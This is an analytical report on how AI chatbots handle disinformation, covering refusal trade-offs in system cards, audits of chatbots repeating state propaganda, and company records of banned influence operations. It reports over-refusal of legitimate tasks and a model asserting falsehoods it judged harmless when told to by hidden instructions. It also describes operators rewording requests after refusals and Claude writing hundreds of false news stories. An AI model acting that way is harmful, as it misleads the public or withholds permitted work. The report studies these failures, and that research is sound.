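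More recent system cards show trade-offs between refusing malicious requests and answering legitimate ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a model that rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also followed hidden instructions to assert something it knew to be false more often than those models did, if it judged the falsehood to be fairly harmless.

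The over-refusal rate a company reports for its model may not apply to other kinds of requests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but in InfoOps Bench it complied with only 70% of requests for harmless political posts. The two results are compatible because the requests in InfoOps Bench are for publishable posts rather than information, and weakened posts count as failures.

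### Training or filters

To an outsider, a refusal learned in training can look the same as one caused by hidden instructions or a filter. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate training from filtering. They could identify some of the filtering for Kimi K3 because Moonshot's system returned an error for 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts before the model could answer. Kimi carried out only about a third of the remaining 145, so the model itself probably also avoids the subject.

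The results for Copilot and ChatGPT suggest that the platform also matters. In the health test, Copilot ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and produced disinformation in 60 of 90 attempts, while ChatGPT ran the closely related GPT-5.1 and produced it in none. The gap may be partly due to the newer model's training. Testing the same model on both platforms would separate the effect of the platform from that of the training.

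According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's two newest models are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Any difference in their refusals on these subjects therefore comes from the safeguards, not the model's training.

Such safeguards can cause many refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long computer-based work. The system had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and passed them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. A tester who compared Fable 5 before and after the change might have concluded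 that Anthropic had retrained the model to refuse less.

These examples concern biology and cybersecurity, and companies may filter disinformation less heavily. But added instructions also affect how models respond to more general harmful requests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled such requests better on its consumer website, where Anthropic adds hidden safety instructions to each conversation. Someone who uses the model through another company's app may not have that protection.

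### Would anyone believe the posts?

A compliance rate measures how often a model writes disinformation on request, but not how many people the text misleads. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 UK adults to guess whether election disinformation came from a person or a model. Participants judged text from nine of the 13 models to be human-written more than half of the time, and text from Llama 3 62% of the time. Such posts would be hard for readers to identify as machine-written, but a reader who believes that a person wrote a post can still reject its claim.

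Leite and colleagues found that texts written for a particular audience used an average of 4.28 persuasion techniques, compared with 3.01 in untargeted texts. They counted the techniques with an automatic classifier and did not measure whether the texts changed readers' minds.

Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run an influence campaign by itself. The model scored in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people, and real people might respond differently.

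Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes in real people's opinions, but their participants had agreed to talk with a chatbot. Someone scrolling past a vaccine scare post may look at it for only two seconds. To test whether such posts change beliefs, researchers could show some people the posts that models wrote in these tests, show others harmless posts, and compare the two groups' beliefs. They would also have to correct the false claims afterwards.

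## Observation of chatbots in use

Researchers wrote the requests in those tests, and nobody published the resulting posts. Audits and misuse records reflect everyday use more closely. In an audit, people question the publicly available versions of chatbots, usually with web search, and check the answers against known facts. Misuse records come from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts on their own services and publish some of the cases.

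### Questions about recent propaganda

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test run in July 2026 by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question that assumed the narrative was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with access to the web.

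NPR counted an answer as a debunk if it opened by answering correctly or challenging the premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. It called an answer that did only some of these muddled, and one that did none a complete failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery. The average is imprecise because there were only 15 narratives. A single narrative that every chatbot failed to debunk on both questions would lower it by nearly 7 percentage points.

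The chatbots also failed less often than search engines, though by a looser standard that was generous to both. In this comparison, NPR counted only a chatbot's complete failures. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link on it repeated the false story uncritically, so one sound link was enough to pass, even if few users would open it. A chatbot could pass with an answer like Meta AI's on the false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

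The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, and failed to challenge the false stories more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. A failure rate on hand-picked propaganda indeed doesn't show how often ordinary users get false answers. But people who have just seen a false story are the most likely to ask about it.

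Google had already updated some of its responses by the time it replied to NPR, and the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Repeating the test with the same questions would show an improvement even if the products handled new propaganda no better than before. Wang and colleagues described the same weakness in fixed public tests of refusal.

### How the scoring changes the result

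NewsGuard (2025) reported that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, almost double the 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots stopped declining to answer. The table gives the percentage of each kind of response, calculated from NewsGuard's figures.

| Response | A year earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18 | 35 |
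| Declined to answer | 31 | 0 |
| Debunked the claim | 51 | 65 |

The chatbots gave more false answers and more correct ones. Under TruthRL's scoring, which subtracts errors from correct answers, their average fell only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30. Whether they got worse therefore depends on how harmful an error is compared with a non-answer.

In the NewsGuard audit *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. Non-answers also account for most of this gap, because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. The 53% therefore includes non-answers as well as answers that contained a falsehood. These non-answers may differ from the abstentions that TruthRL rewards, since a chatbot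 that declines for political reasons may well be able to answer correctly.

The 35% of August 2025 and the 24% of summer 2026 don't show that chatbots have improved, because the 2025 average covers controversial news in general, while the 2026 audit covers pro-China claims. NPR's test used a third set of claims, and counted muddled answers as failures when calculating how often chatbots debunked the claims. The auditors also tested different groups of chatbots.

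Repeating the old questions wouldn't reliably measure progress, because fact-checkers have since published answers to many of them. An auditor would have to put new claims to an old and a new version of the same chatbot on the same day. This is difficult for outsiders because companies often withdraw old versions from their consumer products.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, observed how chatbots' answers change once a correction is online. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing an article on it, and asked again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some of these entries cover several models that made a mistake about the same claim. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions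 it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated.

Most of the errors concerned pictures or videos. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. OpenAI objected that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. That may explain some mistakes, but a model that can't open a picture should say so. When Full Fact asked about an AI-generated picture of a political rally, one Gemini model described it as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. These answers look more like guesses about a picture the models hadn't seen than misreadings of it.

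Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel meant for developers. The company tried the same claims on the Gemini website and found them "consistently debunked". The objection is partly fair, since two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation. But Google ran its check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact checks were already online. Its result doesn't show what Gemini's users would have read while the stories were new.

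The models' answers often improved after Full Fact published a fact check. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right afterwards, as did every model that had been wrong about a mislabelled Green Party video. The models often cited Full Fact's articles, so they probably found the corrections by searching the web. However, Full Fact did not compare these claims with ones it left unchecked, and other outlets may have published corrections in the same days.

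The corrections were also unreliable. Two Gemini models continued to treat a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission as real. Grok withdrew a quotation that it had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

### Are propagandists seeding chatbots?

Propagandists have a reason to write for chatbots if chatbots rely on whatever a search turns up. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard argued that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with falsehoods, which could enter the models' training text or search results.

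Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer another explanation. A data void is a subject that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot that searches for it finds mostly unreliable ones. For example, a search for the HPV vaccine and infertility turns up plenty of medical evidence, but a search for an invented scandal at one small-town vaccination clinic might find only the website where the story originated.

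They also criticise NewsGuard's report, writing that it included neither the full set of prompts nor the scoring scheme, relied on obscure prompts designed to get past safeguards, and grouped answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

On 22 April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five were about details that appeared only on Pravda sites. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

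Twenty-one answers (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four used a Pravda site to support a false claim. None of the 34 citations came in answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have affected those answers too, and that the pattern therefore suggests data voids.

These averages combine results that differed widely between chatbots. ChatGPT and Gemini never cited a Pravda site, and Grok did so six times. The other 28 citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in 35% of its answers to the ten narrower questions. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers without citing the network, so citing Pravda sites and repeating false claims were largely separate problems.

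Gemini's answers to the same question also disagreed 17% of the time about whether the false claim was true, compared with 3–4% for the other chatbots. Guessing would explain this at least as well as grooming or data voids would. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that hallucination was the main cause, partly because several chatbots gave false answers to the same questions, but they say they can't rule it out.

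The study is better evidence about search than about training, because a model that had learned a false claim from its training text could repeat it without citing any website, and counting citations would not detect that. The two explanations are compatible, since a subject that nobody else covers is easiest to fill with false articles. The user gets the same false answer whether or not the Pravda network aims for such gaps. Alyukov and colleagues think it doesn't, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what other media cover.

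The questions probably also explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. All 13 questions in the later study were neutral, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models contradict false claims more often when users ask neutrally.

#### The same claims in English and Mandarin

In a later NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) leaned more toward the data-void explanation. They tested 11 chatbots on ten false pro-China claims, five about Taiwan and five about the West, asking a neutral and a leading question about each claim in both English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the false claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The table gives the percentages by subject.

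| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15 | 25 |
| Taiwan | 33 | 38 |

Lin and Blachez attribute the pattern to the available sources. State media dominate Mandarin-language news, and few foreign outlets report on local politics in Taiwan. When they asked Mistral's chatbot in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, it found no credible evidence of this. It confirmed the petition when they asked in Mandarin, citing Xinhua, China's state news agency. Mistral, a French company, told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones.

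Someone probably planted some of the false material. On the same subject, Copilot cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites that French government investigators say Chinese state media employees run. Reliable reporting on Taiwan would help crowd out such a site, but a company could simply block it.

Each chatbot answered only 20 of these questions in each language, so individual chatbots' results call for caution. Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, for example, is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot Pi did slightly better in Mandarin than in English.

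The audit also can't separate the effects of search and training. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* of a widely used open training dataset. In almost a quarter of the dataset's material on Chinese leaders and institutions, the wording substantially overlapped with that of state-coordinated media. A model trained on such text might favour the official line in Mandarin without searching at all. Post-training may also carry over imperfectly between languages, as it sometimes did in the refusal experiments. Researchers could test for these effects by asking the same questions with web search switched off.

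In NPR's test, the chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. Claude's failed answers cited such sites more often than its successful ones did. This is only weak evidence that bad sources caused the failures, because a poorly covered subject would produce both bad sources and bad answers.

### Influence operations that companies caught

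Audits cover people who want the truth, while the main evidence on people who want to deceive others comes from AI companies' reports on accounts they have banned. OpenAI and Anthropic rate the reach of many of the operations behind these accounts on the six-category Breakout Scale, where Category One, the lowest, is for material confined to one platform.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that in October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

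OpenAI found traces of the campaign online. The most-viewed meme it found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and none of the related videos on one YouTube channel had more than four views. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. The refusal therefore can't explain why the campaign reached so few people, though it may have slowed the operators down. The user's reports also mentioned Chinese open models, which the operators could run on their own computers.

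In a second case, ChatGPT refused one request from an influence operation and fulfilled another. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to a Chinese company working for provincial governments. ChatGPT refused the operators' request for personal insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. But it wrote comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. Fake accounts posted these on X beside links to genuine news stories, and most of the comments got little or no response. OpenAI placed the operation in Category One.

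Many real Americans hold that opinion about data centres, and a comment can express it without saying anything false. The deception was mostly about who was posting. A model that judges only the text of a request has little reason to refuse, and a rule strict enough to stop these comments would also stop a resident who wanted help writing to a local newspaper. OpenAI depends on data centres and so has a stake in this debate, which is a reason to treat its account of the campaign's significance with some caution.

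In the third case, Claude simply failed to refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes one person in rural Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to invent news in support of the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Claude produced at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines, and Anthropic mentions no refusals. Videos matching this material appeared on several platforms, which put the operation in Category Three, but Anthropic found no evidence that it had spread beyond the channels that posted them.

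Claude refused some requests from other operations. It would not name real people as militants for a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, where the security forces could have acted against anyone named. It also declined parts of the work on a paid platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, after identifying one document as political defamation. In both cases, the operators changed their requests and continued. Anthropic banned all the accounts involved.

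#### What determined their reach

The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, higher than the data-centre comments or the Bangladeshi stories, because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Anthropic found that state media generally brought the widest genuine audiences, while most other content drew little or no response.

OpenAI's February report describes something close to a natural experiment on this point. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven posts with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on X from different accounts. One post got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The sample is small and the posts weren't identical, but differences in the writing are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

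Some influence operations hardly need a language model to produce their content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose operators used ChatGPT mainly to promote its website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere online, some under the wrong author's name. If ChatGPT had refused to write the promotional posts, the institute and its articles would still have been in place.

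### What the misuse records leave out

A company can report only the operations it detects on its own service, and it chooses which of those to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. An operator who gave up after the first refusal would leave little to investigate, and one who never aroused suspicion would not appear in the reports. Nobody can therefore use these reports to calculate how often models refuse propagandists or how much propaganda the models write.

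The low reach of the published operations has a similar problem, because Anthropic caught several of them before they could build an audience. Operators who hide well from AI companies may also be better at hiding from social media platforms, so their posts might stay up longer and reach more people.

Operators can also move between services. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian group that returned to ChatGPT a year after OpenAI exposed it, and used other companies' tools to make videos. Anthropic found a Kenyan operation on Claude only after OpenAI shared a tip about activity on OpenAI's own service. When operators run an open model on their own computers, no AI company can see what they do with it.

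For the same reasons, a growing number of cases wouldn't show that misuse is growing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by attackers of all kinds. That may be right, but better detection would also produce more cases. A company could give a clearer picture by publishing how many accounts it reviewed, how many it banned for influence operations, and how often the model had refused those accounts' requests before the ban.

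### Separating training from search and enforcement

When chatbots debunked recent propaganda, search probably supplied most of the facts. The narratives in NPR's test were less than eight months old, so the models could have learned little about many of them in training. The corrections that followed Full Fact's articles came too quickly for retraining to be a likely cause.

But search can't be the whole explanation. In NPR's test, chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and summaries built on search results failed more often. The chatbots must have made better use of what they found, by challenging a false premise or pointing out that every report came from state media. ChatGPT, for example, told the researchers that the Taiwanese petition figures seemed to originate with Chinese state media. Post-training probably contributes to this behavior, but so could a stronger model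 or a more thorough search, and none of these audits compared versions of a chatbot that differed only in their training.

A model can also misuse a good source. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the cited sources. Training that penalises unsupported claims might correct this fault, which better search results would not fix.

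The non-answers from Chinese chatbots could come from training, from a filter or from both, as with Kimi K3 in InfoOps Bench. Microsoft's missing summaries are easier to explain, because a search engine can stop displaying a model's answers without any change to the model.

In the misuse cases, the refusals are the part most likely to come from training. OpenAI attributes both of its examples to the model, and the user who asked about Takaichi could still use ChatGPT for other work, so he had not been banned at that point. Outsiders still can't rule out that a filter caused the refusals. Google, for example, defends Gemini with classifiers and account bans as well as protections within the model.

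The companies ended these operations on their services by banning accounts, rather than through model refusals. A model usually has access to one conversation at a time, and a request for comments about electricity prices looks harmless on its own. Investigators can see that 29 accounts are running the same program, or that the same group of accounts produced both comments in the voices of ordinary Americans and work reports on how to avoid detection by social media platforms.
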